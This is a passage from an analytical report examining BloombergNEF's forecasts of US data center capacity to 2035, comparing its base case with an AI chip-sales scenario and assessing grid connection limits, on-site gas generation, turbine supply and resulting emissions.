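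A real completion rate would divide the capacity that BNEF expects developers to finish by the capacity of the whole pipeline. BNEF's summary gives only the pipeline's growth, not its size. According to an undated BloombergNEF podcast episode, *Data Centers Could Supercharge US Gas Demand*, the projects then in the pipeline would have needed more electricity than 100 nuclear plants could supply, which suggests a total above 100 GW.

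Other trackers have much longer lists. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) puts the proposed US projects still looking for power at roughly 600 GW. BNEF expects capacity to grow by about a quarter of that, 147 GW, from the end of 2025 to 2035. By this comparison, BNEF already assumes in its base case that developers will abandon or postpone most of the proposed capacity.

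### Who would build the new data centers

BNEF's July forecast was its first to separate hyperscalers from other developers. BNEF expects hyperscalers' capacity to triple by 2035 and other developers' to nearly quintuple. The 2025 figures below are estimated from those growth rates and add up to the 47 GW that BNEF reported. The construction times are BNEF's totals minus its preconstruction times.

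| | Hyperscalers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at end of 2025 | about 19 GW | about 28 GW |
| Capacity in 2035 | 57 GW | 138 GW |
| Preconstruction time | 3 years | 5.7 years |
| Construction time | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Total development time | 5.3 years | 8.4 years |

The two capacity figures for 2035 add up to 195 GW because they are rounded. Developers other than the four hyperscalers would account for about three-quarters of the growth, and the hyperscalers' share of capacity would fall from about 40% to 29%.

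Hyperscalers may still end up using a good part of the 138 GW, because they also rent space in buildings that other companies develop. BNEF's category covers established colocation companies, businesses that have never run a data center, and large technology companies outside the four, such as Oracle.

Hyperscalers finish data centers about three years sooner than other developers, and they gain 2.7 of those years before construction begins. Latitude Media attributes success at this stage to expertise in financing, land, power and deals with future customers. BNEF says the risk of failure has historically fallen once construction begins, but it is watching places such as West Texas where that risk may be rising.

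Many of the largest projects belong to companies without that expertise. BNEF studied the 150 largest announced projects and found that 52 of the top 100 came from companies that had "never built one before". Those 52 projects total 87 GW, averaging about 1.7 GW each. "One" could mean any data center or only a very large one, but BNEF's summary also refers to "first-time data center owners".

The 87 GW is the full announced size of the projects, and BNEF presumably counts only part of it, so subtracting the 87 GW from the forecast would be wrong. BNEF says that inexperience increases the risk of problems but may not lead to cancellations. A newcomer can hire an experienced contractor, or sell a site with a secure power supply to a company that knows how to build on it.

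Experienced companies are attempting much bigger projects than before. BNEF measures this with a "developer scaling factor", which is the size of a planned project divided by the size of the largest project its developer has completed. For example, a company whose largest data center is 100 megawatts has a factor of 8.7 if it plans one of 870 megawatts. The median factor for the 100 largest projects rose from 2.1 at the start of the period BNEF examined to 8.7 in the fourth quarter of 2025.

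BloombergNEF gives the start of that period as "1Q 2015", which may be a typing error for the first quarter of 2025. The factor rose from 2.1 to 8.7 over almost 11 years if the printed date is right, but in only nine months if it should be 2025. The shorter period fits Limandibhratha's description of how fast projects have grown, but only BloombergNEF can confirm the date.

BNEF also can't calculate the factor for first-time developers, since they have no completed project to divide by. If 52 of the 100 largest projects come from such companies, the median of 8.7 covers at most the other 48, unless BNEF treats newcomers in some special way. The typical project among the rest is therefore probably almost nine times as large as anything its developer has finished.

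### What shorter development times add

BNEF says development times are getting shorter, which affects its forecast. Faster development brings existing projects forward rather than creating new ones, so some that would have opened in 2036 or 2037 now count toward 2035. Since BNEF expects developers to add about 15 GW a year in the early 2030s, finishing every project a year earlier would raise the 2035 total by roughly 15 GW.

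BNEF's public figures don't show how much faster development has become. Kou and Limandibhratha's April 2025 figures come to 7.2 years for all US developers together. The July 2026 summary gives separate figures for hyperscalers and other developers but no overall average. Weighting each group by its expected 2035 capacity gives an average of 7.5 years, slightly longer than before. The average would be below 7.2 years only if hyperscalers made up more than about 39% of the total.

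Hyperscalers and other developers may both have become faster while the other developers, who are slower, gained market share, which would leave the average about the same. The forecast depends on the mix of developers as much as on their speed. BNEF reports that most of the new capacity in its pipeline comes from companies other than the hyperscalers, and those companies typically need more than eight years.

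Axios reported that, according to BNEF, developers are shortening development times by installing gas-fired generators at their sites, which avoids long waits for a grid connection. Growing local opposition is lengthening development times and has led to a wave of cancellations.

### Whether historic build rates are too generous

Daly's concern that historic build rates may be "too generous" is serious, because those rates come from smaller data centers, and more of their developers had built one before. Those developers also faced less competition for workers and electrical equipment, shorter waits for grid connections and much less political opposition. Historic rates predate the moves to slow or pause new projects in Texas, New York and Pennsylvania that BloombergNEF's *States Put Data Centers on Pause* describes. Texas alone has about 20% of the US pipeline.

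On the other hand, BNEF's most recent forecast that can be checked against actual results was too low. Developers added about twice as much capacity in 2025 as BNEF had expected, even though many of the same obstacles already existed.

That result is reassuring about the next few years, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s. The 2035 forecast depends heavily on how many early-stage projects get built. That hardly matters for a 2025 forecast, because nearly everything that opened in 2025 was already under construction when the year began. The repeated increases in BNEF's forecast show that developers announced more than BNEF had expected, but it will take years to find out how much of that they build.

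Estimates of near-term construction are broadly compatible with the base case, even those from skeptics of developers' schedules. According to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026), the energy research firm Sightline Climate found that developers planned to complete 16 GW in 2026, but it expected 30% to 50% of the projects to face delays. If the delayed projects are of average size, 8 to 11 GW would open on time.

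Business Report cites a forecast of 37 GW for 2027 by the market research company IIR Energy, but land clearing had not begun for about 20 GW of that by 4 August 2026. SynMax finds that projects typically take about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so it expects 2027 completions only in the low 20s of gigawatts. Together, these reduced estimates total at least 28 GW over two years, which is close to the 14 GW a year in BNEF's base case. The comparison is approximate because the firms may define capacity and completion differently.

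The larger risk is in the 76 GW that BNEF expects between 2031 and 2035, because more of it depends on projects that are still at an early stage. If developers built a quarter less than BNEF expects over the whole decade, capacity in 2035 would be about 157 GW instead of 194 GW. Capacity would fall to BNEF's December forecast of 106 GW only if 60% of the expected growth didn't happen, which would mean developers building at about half their 2025 pace.

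## The July 2026 scenario built from AI chip sales

BNEF derives its base case from the data centers developers say they will build. In July 2026 it added a second scenario based on forecast sales of AI chips. BNEF took the sales forecast from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research service for investors, and worked out how much data center capacity those chips would need.

BloombergNEF says the chips could need as much as 325 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. That is far more than it expects developers to build. Utility Dive reports that the scenario exceeds the base case by 42 GW in 2030, more than four times New York City's peak load, and by 63 GW in 2033.

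### How chip sales become gigawatts

BNEF hasn't published its inputs, and Bloomberg Intelligence's outlook is available only to clients. But the research group Epoch AI publishes a similar calculation for chips that manufacturers have already sold. It covers the first three of the five steps below. A forecast for the United States in 2033 also requires the last two.

1. Estimate how many chips of each type manufacturers sell. Chipmakers rarely disclose this, so Epoch AI splits Nvidia's revenue by chip model and uses estimated prices to get the number of units.
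2. Multiply each number by the chip's thermal design power, which is roughly the most power it can draw for a sustained period.
3. Add the power for everything else: the rest of the server, networking, cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 2.5, a figure based on a data center with one type of Nvidia server.
4. Subtract the chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years.
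5. Multiply by the share of the remaining chips that are in the United States.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is an example, though these are not BNEF's numbers. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised the chip's power rating by 500 watts, to 2,300. Nvidia sells it in a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The GPUs alone can draw 166 kilowatts. With Epoch AI's multiplier, the rack needs about 414 kilowatts of data center capacity, enough for some 310 homes.

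A million Rubin GPUs would need 2.3 GW for the chips and 5.75 GW in total. If buyers put 64% of them in the United States, as BNEF expects for AI chips overall, they would add about 3.7 GW to US capacity. Reaching the full 325 GW would take about 57 million of these GPUs. By 2033, owners would have retired most of the chips they bought in 2027, so that capacity would count toward the total only if new chips had replaced them.

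Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the overhead as "roughly twice" the chips' own power, not 2.5 times, which would cut the 5.75 GW to 4.6 GW. Even for past sales, the high end of most of Epoch AI's estimates is about double the low end, and BNEF is working from sales that mostly haven't happened yet.

The US share is also open to question. Tom's Hardware reported that BNEF expects the United States to have 64% of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by power demand, which matches 207 GW out of 325 GW. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Shares of computing capacity and power can differ because newer chips do more calculations per watt, but if the US share of power were also 72%, the United States would account for 234 GW of the 325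 GW.

### Whether the results fit together

Itdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* reported that data centers worldwide would use an additional 1,935 TWh a year by 2033, nearly as much electricity as India uses. TechSpot gives the same number as data centers' total use, not an increase. Itdaily doesn't explicitly link the number to the chip scenario, but it fits the scenario well. Running continuously, 325 GW would use 2,847 TWh a year, so 1,935 TWh implies 68% utilization, close to the 67% estimated earlier for BNEF's base case in 2035.

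At 68% utilization, the 207 GW in the United States would use about 1,230 TWh a year. The earlier estimate for all US data centers in 2035 under the base case was about 1,140 TWh.

The scenario is also well above BloombergNEF's global forecast. BloombergNEF expects data centers worldwide to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, roughly four times current consumption and an increase of about 1,770 TWh. The chip scenario has a larger increase two years earlier, from AI alone.

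The 63 GW gap is harder to explain. Subtracting it from 207 GW leaves a base case of 144 GW in 2033. BNEF's published figures are 118 GW for 2030 and 194 GW for 2035, which would put 2033 at about 164 GW if growth were steady. Growth may not be steady, but for the total to be 144 GW in 2033, developers would have to add less than 9 GW a year from 2031 to 2033 and then 25 GW a year in 2034 and 2035. BNEF has said nothing publicly that explains such a slowdown and rebound.

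BNEF may be comparing the 207 GW with only the new capacity in the base case. It describes the 207 GW as capacity added from 2023 on, so a fair comparison would exclude capacity the United States already had at the start of that period. If the base case reaches 164 GW in 2033 and 144 GW of that is new, the United States started with about 20 GW.

A stock of 20 GW seems low. Latitude Media reported that BNEF counted 34.7 GW for 2024, so capacity would have grown by almost three-quarters in about two years. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, an average of 20 GW, so 20 GW of data centers would have had to run at full power all year. BNEF's estimates of consumption have been lower than the laboratory's, so 20 GW is possible, but a figure closer to 30 GW seems more plausible.

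Alternatively, BNEF may have subtracted the base case's total installed capacity from the chip scenario's added capacity, which would mix two measures and leave the strange growth path unexplained. Utility Dive's report doesn't clarify which explanation is right, because it describes the 207 GW as "demand by 2033" without mentioning that it is an addition.

The base case and the chip scenario may also differ in whether they include cooling. An earlier BloombergNEF pipeline chart counted only IT load. If the base case does too, while the chip scenario covers whole sites, about 27 GW of the scenario's 207 GW is cooling and other overhead (at a PUE of 1.15), and the true gap is smaller.

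BNEF hasn't published enough figures to resolve any of this, so the 63 GW gap is best read as a rough number. If the straight-line figure of 164 GW were correct, the gap would be 43 GW, hardly more than in 2030.

### Why the scenario is an upper bound, and for what

BNEF calls the scenario an "upper bound" on how much the pipeline could grow. It shows what would happen "if there were no other constraints", meaning that everyone who buys a chip also finds a building with enough power to run it. BNEF attributes the gap between this scenario and its base case to energy constraints. That is probably mostly right, but the base case relies on historic build rates, which also reflect failed financing, refused permits and developers who changed their minds.

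The word "bound" is a little strong because the scenario depends on a single sales forecast, from Bloomberg Intelligence, which could be too low. At least one other forecast is also higher than the scenario. Adding the 42 GW gap to the base case gives about 160 GW in 2030, while Utility Dive reported that S&P expects more than 180 GW.

The scenario also omits the many servers that run websites, company databases and video streaming, because it counts only AI servers. BNEF says the real shortfall is therefore larger than 63 GW.

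BNEF doesn't say how much larger the gap would be, but its other figures allow an estimate. AI accounts for about half of the capacity in the base case for 2035. If its share is also about half in 2033, AI would have about 72 GW if the base case total is 144 GW, or 82 GW if it is 164 GW. The chips would need 207 GW, leaving a shortfall of 125 to 135 GW, about twice the published gap.

This is probably too high. BNEF lists colocation separately from AI training and inference, but some of the space that colocation companies rent out will hold AI servers. A chip count includes those servers wherever they are. The same difference may explain why BNEF counted only about 5 GW of AI capacity in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Even if only 64% of that was in the United States, that would be 19 GW. Some of those chips were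 still uninstalled, but it's unlikely that three-quarters were.

### Four ways the gap could close

Chips can't outnumber the spaces for them in data centers for long, because companies won't keep buying expensive chips they can't plug in. BNEF gives four ways the 63 GW gap could close, and simple arithmetic shows how large each change would have to be to close it alone.

Owners could replace their chips sooner, so that more new chips would take over the space and power used by old ones and fewer would need a new building. Newer chips do more work per watt, so owners who are short of power have a good reason to replace old ones early. If manufacturers sold enough chips each year to use 40 GW (an invented number), the chips in service would need 240 GW with a six-year life and 160 GW with a four-year life. BNEF hasn't published the lifetime it assumes, so outsiders can't tell how much it could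 be shortened.

Companies could put more of their chips in other countries. The US share of the 325 GW would have to fall from 64% to 44%. That would be a big reversal of the pattern since 2022, and other countries would need enough spare power to run the chips.

Companies could buy fewer chips than Bloomberg Intelligence expects, about 30% fewer if the other assumptions stayed the same. A fall in AI spending or a shortage of chips could cause this.

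The last possibility is that developers build data centers and power supplies at what BNEF calls "unprecedented rates". They would have to add about 8 GW a year on top of the 14 or 15 GW in the base case, which would be almost twice what they added in 2025. BNEF doubts that the credible on-site gas generation developers have announced would be enough for this unless the grid also connects data centers much faster.

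These changes could easily happen together, and the first three would leave the base case intact. A large gap in 2033 therefore means only that, on Bloomberg Intelligence's numbers, chip supply wouldn't hold back BNEF's base case. It isn't a sign that the base case is too low.

### Chip-based forecasts from 2025

Other researchers had already used chips to forecast electricity demand. Berkeley Lab's reports start from equipment shipments. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy projected that GPUs would account for about 4% of US electricity sales by 2027. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used growth in Nvidia's sales to build scenarios to 2030. Three forecasts from 2025 use methods close enough to BNEF's to compare.

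| Forecast | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, as reported by ITU | AI data centers worldwide, total | 21 GW in 2025, 68 GW in 2027, up to 327 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, as reported by Modern Power Systems | AI capacity in the United States, total | about 5 GW in 2025, more than 50 GW in 2030 |
| London Economics International | New AI chips worldwide, 2025–2030 | enough for 63 GW |
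| BloombergNEF (2026) | New AI capacity worldwide, 2023–2033 | up to 325 GW, with 207 GW in the United States |

RAND, a US research organization, extrapolated the exponential growth in chip supply. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and a RAND newsletter in the Archive of Political Emails both give the results, and the newsletter adds that AI data centers could need another 10 GW in 2025. RAND's projection reaches 327 GW in 2030, three years before BNEF's reaches a similar 325 GW. Chip sales must therefore grow more slowly in Bloomberg Intelligence's outlook than on RAND's trend line.

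So far RAND's forecast looks low, if anything. The forecast for 2025 was 21 GW, but Epoch AI's count of chips sold by the end of that year comes to 30 GW. Part of the difference may be in how each group allows for overhead, and delivered chips aren't always running yet. The 2030 figure still depends on four more years of growth at around 70% to 80% a year.

EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, worked with Epoch AI on a much lower forecast. Epoch AI says the two organizations looked at growth in both chip production and AI investment. The forecast started from about 5 GW for the United States, which was the same as BNEF's estimate of AI capacity in December 2025 and well below the 19 GW that Epoch AI's later chip count suggests.

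### Did London Economics show that there weren't enough chips?

If the consulting firm London Economics International was right about chip supply, BNEF's base case is probably too high, because it includes even more growth than the forecasts the firm rejected.

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) added up data center forecasts from grid operators and utilities covering 77% of the US power sector, using the low forecast where several were available. These forecasts totaled 57 GW of demand growth from 2025 to 2030. BNEF's base case projects growth of about 83 GW nationwide over the same six years.

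The firm then converted those gigawatts into a number of chips. It started with the power rating of an efficient AI chip from 2023, added power for other equipment and cooling, and assumed the total would rise by about 3% a year. This gave just over 1,500 watts per chip in 2025 and about 1,750 watts in 2030. By this calculation, US data centers would need 5.8 million new chips a year.

It estimated supply by applying growth rates, based on semiconductor industry forecasts, to the 3.85 million data center GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed growth would slow from 19% in 2024 to 7.6% by the end of the decade, bringing output to 7.9 million chips in 2030. The chips made from 2025 to 2030 could support 63 GW of data centers worldwide, and the United States would need 90% of them. London Economics International's *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not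 be supported* (2025) made this the headline finding.

The firm described each assumption as conservative. Its assumed growth rates were generous for the chip industry as a whole, but production of AI chips can grow much faster than the industry because manufacturers can shift production from other chips. The count also left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Chip output since then has not supported the argument. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. That is more than half of the roughly 1.4 million AI chips per quarter that London Economics' growth rates allow for from all manufacturers in 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, though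 much of this growth comes from better chips rather than more chips.

London Economics was closer on the number of chips than on their power. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* article from July that used Epoch AI's count of about 20 million AI chips in data centers. London Economics' figures imply about 17 million by then. But Nvidia's Rubin chip is rated at 2,300 watts, which with overhead means at least 4,600 watts of data center capacity per chip. London Economics expected 1,750 watts in 2030. Nvidia began shipping Rubin only in the second half of 2026, so most of this effect is still to come. As London Economics pointed out, larger chips use more of each silicon wafer, so factories can make fewer of them. This offsets part of the error, but probably not most of it.

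London Economics also underestimated the US share. It considered 90% unrealistic because it put the US share of global chip demand at slightly less than half, citing the 53% of Nvidia's revenue that came from customers outside the country in fiscal 2025. But customers abroad can install chips in the United States, and Epoch AI's 72% comes from tracking where the chips went.

The utility forecasts may still have been wrong. London Economics also pointed to duplicate requests for power, and that argument doesn't depend on chips.

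### Whether chips or power will run short first

Forecasters still disagree about chip supply. In *Datacenters 2027*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect companies to complete more than 50 GW of data centers worldwide in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed about 25 GW, but they reply that just 40 campuses already in advanced construction will deliver more than 24 GW that year. If they are right about 2027, BNEF's 325 GW, which averages about 33 GW a year, looks less extreme than the name "upper bound" suggests. However, the SemiAnalysis figure includes data centers that aren't for AI.

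They also warn that memory and processor chips could replace power and buildings as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. That would reduce the gap by lowering chip sales, the third of the four ways BNEF lists. The International Energy Agency, however, reported in November that electricity production and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centers, and that the bottleneck was the grid, not the supply of chips (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

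## How the new data centers would get power: grid connections and on-site gas

In BNEF's base case, nearly 15 GW of new data centers need power each year, more than the US grid has ever connected in a single year. BNEF expects developers to cover the difference with gas-fired generators at the data centers. How much gas they need depends on how fast the grid can connect new sites, and there are two published figures for the record pace.

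### What a grid connection requires

A developer starts by telling the local utility where the data center will be and how much power it will draw. Planners then simulate the grid with the new load to see which equipment it would overload. They test days of extreme heat or cold and outages of a major line or power plant. The upgrades needed can include new transmission lines and larger transformers, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). The utility has to design the upgrades, order the equipment, secure land for any new lines and build everything before it can supply the full load.

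The think tank paper *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) says developers can build a data center in 18 to 24 months, but connecting it to the grid takes four to five years. Some approvals take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review reports data centers building off-grid gas plants* (2026). One reason for the delays is that much of the work has to happen in order. A utility can't choose a transformer until a study of the connection determines what is required, and high-power transformers can then take up to five years to arrive, Tom's Hardware reported.

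The grid also needs enough power plants to serve the new load, and those plants have to apply for their own connections, which can also take years. In 2025, developers applied to connect 377 GW of new capacity, most of it storage, in the seven regions with independent grid operators, according to the Business Council for Sustainable Energy's *Sustainable Energy in America 2026 Factbook* (2026). The consulting firm ICF found that PJM and ERCOT have no spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027 (Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*).

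Waiting for power is expensive because every month of delay postpones the return on the chips, which are worth far more than the power supply, according to Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026). Building a power plant usually costs more than connecting to the grid, but BNEF associate Musfika Mishi told MIT Technology Review that speed is the biggest motivation for on-site power. A developer can build an on-site plant without approval from a utility or grid operator, according to Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap*.

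### Two versions of the shortfall

BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. If that rate doesn't increase, it says, developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet demand in its base case. Tom's Hardware, describing the same forecast, gives the record as 7.1 GW and says that connecting that much each year through 2035 would leave a 19 GW shortfall even after counting on-site gas.

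Both calculations should start from the 147 GW that BNEF expects developers to add in the ten years to the end of 2035.

| | BNEF's summary | Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Record connected in one year | 10 GW | 7.1 GW |
| Ten years at that rate | 100 GW | 71 GW |
| Growth left over | 47 GW | 76 GW |
| Published result | 48 GW of on-site gas needed | 19 GW short after on-site gas |
| On-site gas this implies | 48 GW | 57 GW |

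The numbers in the first version add up, since the difference between 47 and 48 GW is small enough to come from rounding. The numbers in the second version add up only if BNEF expects about 57 GW of on-site gas by 2035, and BNEF hasn't published such a figure. The closest figure is the 69 GW of announced gas plants with a target date, which would leave a shortfall of 7 GW instead of 19 GW.

The figures for 2025 also support a record of about 10 GW. Data center capacity grew that year by about 12 GW according to BNEF and 11 GW according to SynMax. Very little of that could have run on on-site gas, because only 2 GW of on-site gas was operating worldwide in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). At least 9 GW therefore probably relied on the grid. Some of this growth may have been at older sites that already had a connection,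 so the match isn't exact.

BNEF's web page listed 10 GW and 48 GW in July and still did in September, two months after the press reports, so the 48 GW figure is better supported. The 7.1 GW figure could come from the full report and measure something else. For example, it might be the average power drawn by 10 GW of newly connected data centers.

Even the better-supported calculation assumes that every year for a decade will equal the best year so far. If the grid connected an average of 7.1 GW a year, developers would need 76 GW of on-site gas. Each additional gigawatt connected per year would reduce that need by 10 GW over the decade. At 12 GW a year, developers would need 27 GW, and at a little under 15 GW a year, they wouldn't need any in the base case.

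### How much on-site gas developers have announced

BNEF's count of planned on-site gas has grown quickly. In March 2026, BNEF was tracking 114 GW in 115 projects worldwide, almost 90% of them in the United States. By July, its US outlook included 124 GW. In November, its worldwide total was 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). MIT Technology Review gave a lower figure for October, just over 115 GW in more than 100 US plants, perhaps because the magazine used another tracker or stricter criteria.

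The base case requires 48 GW, or 39% of the capacity announced by July. BNEF had found target dates for only 56% of the announced capacity, or 69 GW. If only the projects with target dates went ahead, developers would have to complete about 70% of that 69 GW by 2035. BNEF describes another 50 GW as speculative, with no timeline.

BNEF's summary misleadingly describes the whole 124 GW as "being built". Latitude Media reported that only a small share was under construction and that most projects hadn't named an equipment supplier. About 7.5 GW was under construction in March.

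Data centers would need on-site gas well before 2035. BNEF expects developers to add 71 GW of data centers from 2026 to 2030, and the grid could connect 50 GW of that at its record pace. The other 21 GW would need on-site gas by the end of 2030. If developers finish the 7.5 GW that was under construction in March, they would still have to start and complete about 13 GW more within four years, which seems possible if they can get the equipment.

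The AI chip scenario exceeds the base case by 63 GW in 2033. Meeting that extra demand with on-site gas too would bring total on-site gas capacity to roughly 111 GW. Developers would then have to build nearly 90% of the capacity they had announced by July, including most of the speculative projects, which is why BNEF doubts that the chip scenario can rely on on-site gas.

### Turbines, gas supply and early technical problems

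Buyers ordered 51 GW of gas turbines in 2025 and another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Annual orders had been 11 GW or less for years before 2024. At the first-quarter pace, orders for all of 2026 would total 72 GW, more than the 66 GW ordered in 2000, shortly before the power industry's last downturn.

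Data center developers compete with utilities and other power companies for gas turbines. Manufacturers have a backlog, so developers that haven't ordered turbines may wait a long time for them, even if an on-site plant spares them the wait for a grid connection. They can avoid some of the turbine delay by using fuel cells, which S&P Global (2026) lists among the other sources of power for data centers.

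Fuel supply could also become a constraint. *Clean Energy Is Poised to Set New Records in the US* (Kaufman, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that BNEF expects US gas production to go from a surplus to a deficit as soon as 2028. S&P Global's Doug Giuffre expects demand from data centers and liquefied natural gas exports to push up prices in some regions. Off-grid data centers would be especially exposed to higher gas prices because they can't switch to cheaper electricity from elsewhere.

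According to Latitude Media, BNEF found that two early projects had reported "performance challenges" after they started up: Stargate Abilene, an Oracle-backed campus in Texas, and Colossus 1, an AI data center in Memphis. BNEF took this as a sign that some capacity may take longer to reach full output. The public accounts don't describe the faults, so it's hard to know whether other sites will have them. But both are among the most advanced gas-powered projects, and many of the companies planning larger ones have never built a data center.

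### Why most sites still want a grid link

Latitude Media reported that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which uses gas turbines and batteries, was the only fully off-grid data center operating in July 2026. It opened in record time, partly because it ran dozens of gas generators without permits. Court cases over the turbines in Memphis were still going on in November, according to Newsroom America.

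BNEF expects most data centers to have grid connections eventually. Many developers plan to run their sites on their own gas plants until the utility is ready. The grid has thousands of generators, so the loss of one rarely matters to a customer. An off-grid site has to buy spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, and it has to constantly match its power supply to its computers' changing load. Tim Hade of Voltus, a company that pays electricity customers to adjust their use, said forecasters underestimate how hard this is at the scale of a data center. It requires highly skilled electrical workers, and "there just aren't enough of those people."

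In *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers*, Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) argue that connecting to the grid is also cleaner and more affordable. They work for RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy. They agree that long waits for a grid connection give developers a powerful incentive to get power elsewhere.

Moving sites from temporary gas plants to the grid doesn't reduce the 48 GW, because each move uses some of that year's connection capacity and leaves less for new sites. If the grid connects 100 GW over the decade and developers build 147 GW, about 47 GW will still lack a grid connection in 2035. Data centers nationwide can stop relying on on-site gas only if connections speed up enough to clear the backlog.

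### What on-site gas would emit

BloombergNEF estimated in November 2026 that on-site gas plants at US data centers would emit greenhouse gases equivalent to 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if developers built everything they had announced. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of Bloomberg's founder, Michael Bloomberg, commissioned the report and also funds campaigns against coal and gas power. The report argues for faster grid connections, and an estimate that assumes every project goes ahead suits that argument.

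The same report says the plants would "boost emissions" by the equivalent of 10% of US power sector emissions in 2025. That figure and the 345 million tonnes can't both describe the plants' total emissions, because the power sector would then emit 3,450 million tonnes, more than twice the real level. An earlier Bloomberg estimate put the emissions of 99 proposed plants at about 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to Business Report, and Fortune (2026) reported that this would raise US power emissions by 20%. These figures imply about 1,590 million tonnes for the whole sector, so 345 million tonnes would be about 22%.

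BNEF probably means that 345 million tonnes is what the plants would emit, while 10% is the net increase after subtracting what the grid would have emitted to supply the same electricity. The report makes that comparison just before it gives the 10%, saying that on-site gas produces more emissions per unit of electricity than the grid does. It doesn't explain the calculation in its summary, but rough numbers show that this reading is possible:

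1. Suppose the on-site plants emit 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, between the rates of an efficient large gas plant and a simple turbine. Then 345 million tonnes corresponds to 690 TWh a year.
2. US power plants generated 4,514 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global. Dividing 1,590 million tonnes by that gives a grid average of 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour.
3. At that rate, the grid would emit about 243 million tonnes to supply 690 TWh. The net increase from using on-site gas would be 102 million tonnes, or 6% of the sector's emissions.
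4. For the net increase to reach 10%, the grid would have to emit about 0.27 tonnes per megawatt-hour, roughly a quarter less than in 2025. That is a reasonable assumption for the mid-2030s.

Which figure to use depends on what would happen without the gas plants. If the data centers would get grid power at about the same time, the net figure measures the harm from choosing gas. If they couldn't open at all without on-site gas, most of the 345 million tonnes would be additional.

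Developers are unlikely to build all the gas plants they have announced. BNEF expects only 67.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in the United States through 2030, according to Kaufman and colleagues, and Fortune noted that the announcements include phantom projects and long shots. If developers built only the 48 GW that the base case needs, with the same emissions per gigawatt as the full set, the plants would emit about 100 million tonnes a year, or 6% of the power sector's 2025 emissions. This assumes that BNEF's 345 million tonnes covers the 165 GW in its November count. If it covers only the 115 GW that MIT Technology Review reported, the result is about 144 million tonnes, or 9%.

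In July, the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, published a much higher estimate of emissions, which could rival Australia's (Wittenberg, 2026, *US data center power plants' emissions could rival Australia's, report says*). The group counted at least 74 planned fossil-fuel plants that would emit nearly 662 million tons a year (Clean Energy Group, 2026), about twice Bloomberg's figure from fewer plants. To reach that total, the 126 GW of capacity in Bloomberg's estimate would have to emit about 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour, even running at full power all year. The group probably counted the most the plants could emit rather than what they would emit in normal use. It also estimated nearly 160,000 tons a year of other air pollutants, including 44,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which harm people living nearby.

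How long the plants run may matter more than how many there are. BNEF warns that developers who have paid for a gas plant may find it cheaper to keep using it after they get a grid connection. Mishi called this "fossil fuel lock-in."

### Solar, wind and storage

BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026), published five days before the emissions report, is more hopeful about the grid. It forecasts record additions of clean power, driven by data center demand and tax credits, with natural gas competing to supply the new load. Kaufman and colleagues put the additions at 89 GW of clean energy in 2026, and more in 2027. BNEF also raised its forecast for onshore wind through 2036 by 15%, to 99.7 GW, partly because of data centers.

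The two publications are compatible. Most new solar and wind farms supply the grid, so only data centers with a grid connection benefit from them. BNEF says renewables have played an "extremely limited role" at the data centers themselves, because they need more land than gas plants and can't produce power on demand. Hall Welborn, who co-wrote BNEF's clean energy outlook, said data centers were helping renewable energy but that the effect was "tainted by the growing gas pipeline."

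Over a full year, new solar and wind could supply much of the electricity needed for data center growth. Kaufman and colleagues report that BNEF expects data centers to draw 120 GW on average by 2035, about five times the current level. That implies utilization of 62%, within the range of 59% to 71% estimated earlier. Average demand would rise by about 10 GW a year, and each year's increase would use a little under 90 TWh annually. S&P Global counts 27 GW of large solar projects and 6 GW of wind added in 2025. Those would generate roughly 77 TWh a year if solar ran at about a quarter of capacity and wind at a third, which is typical.

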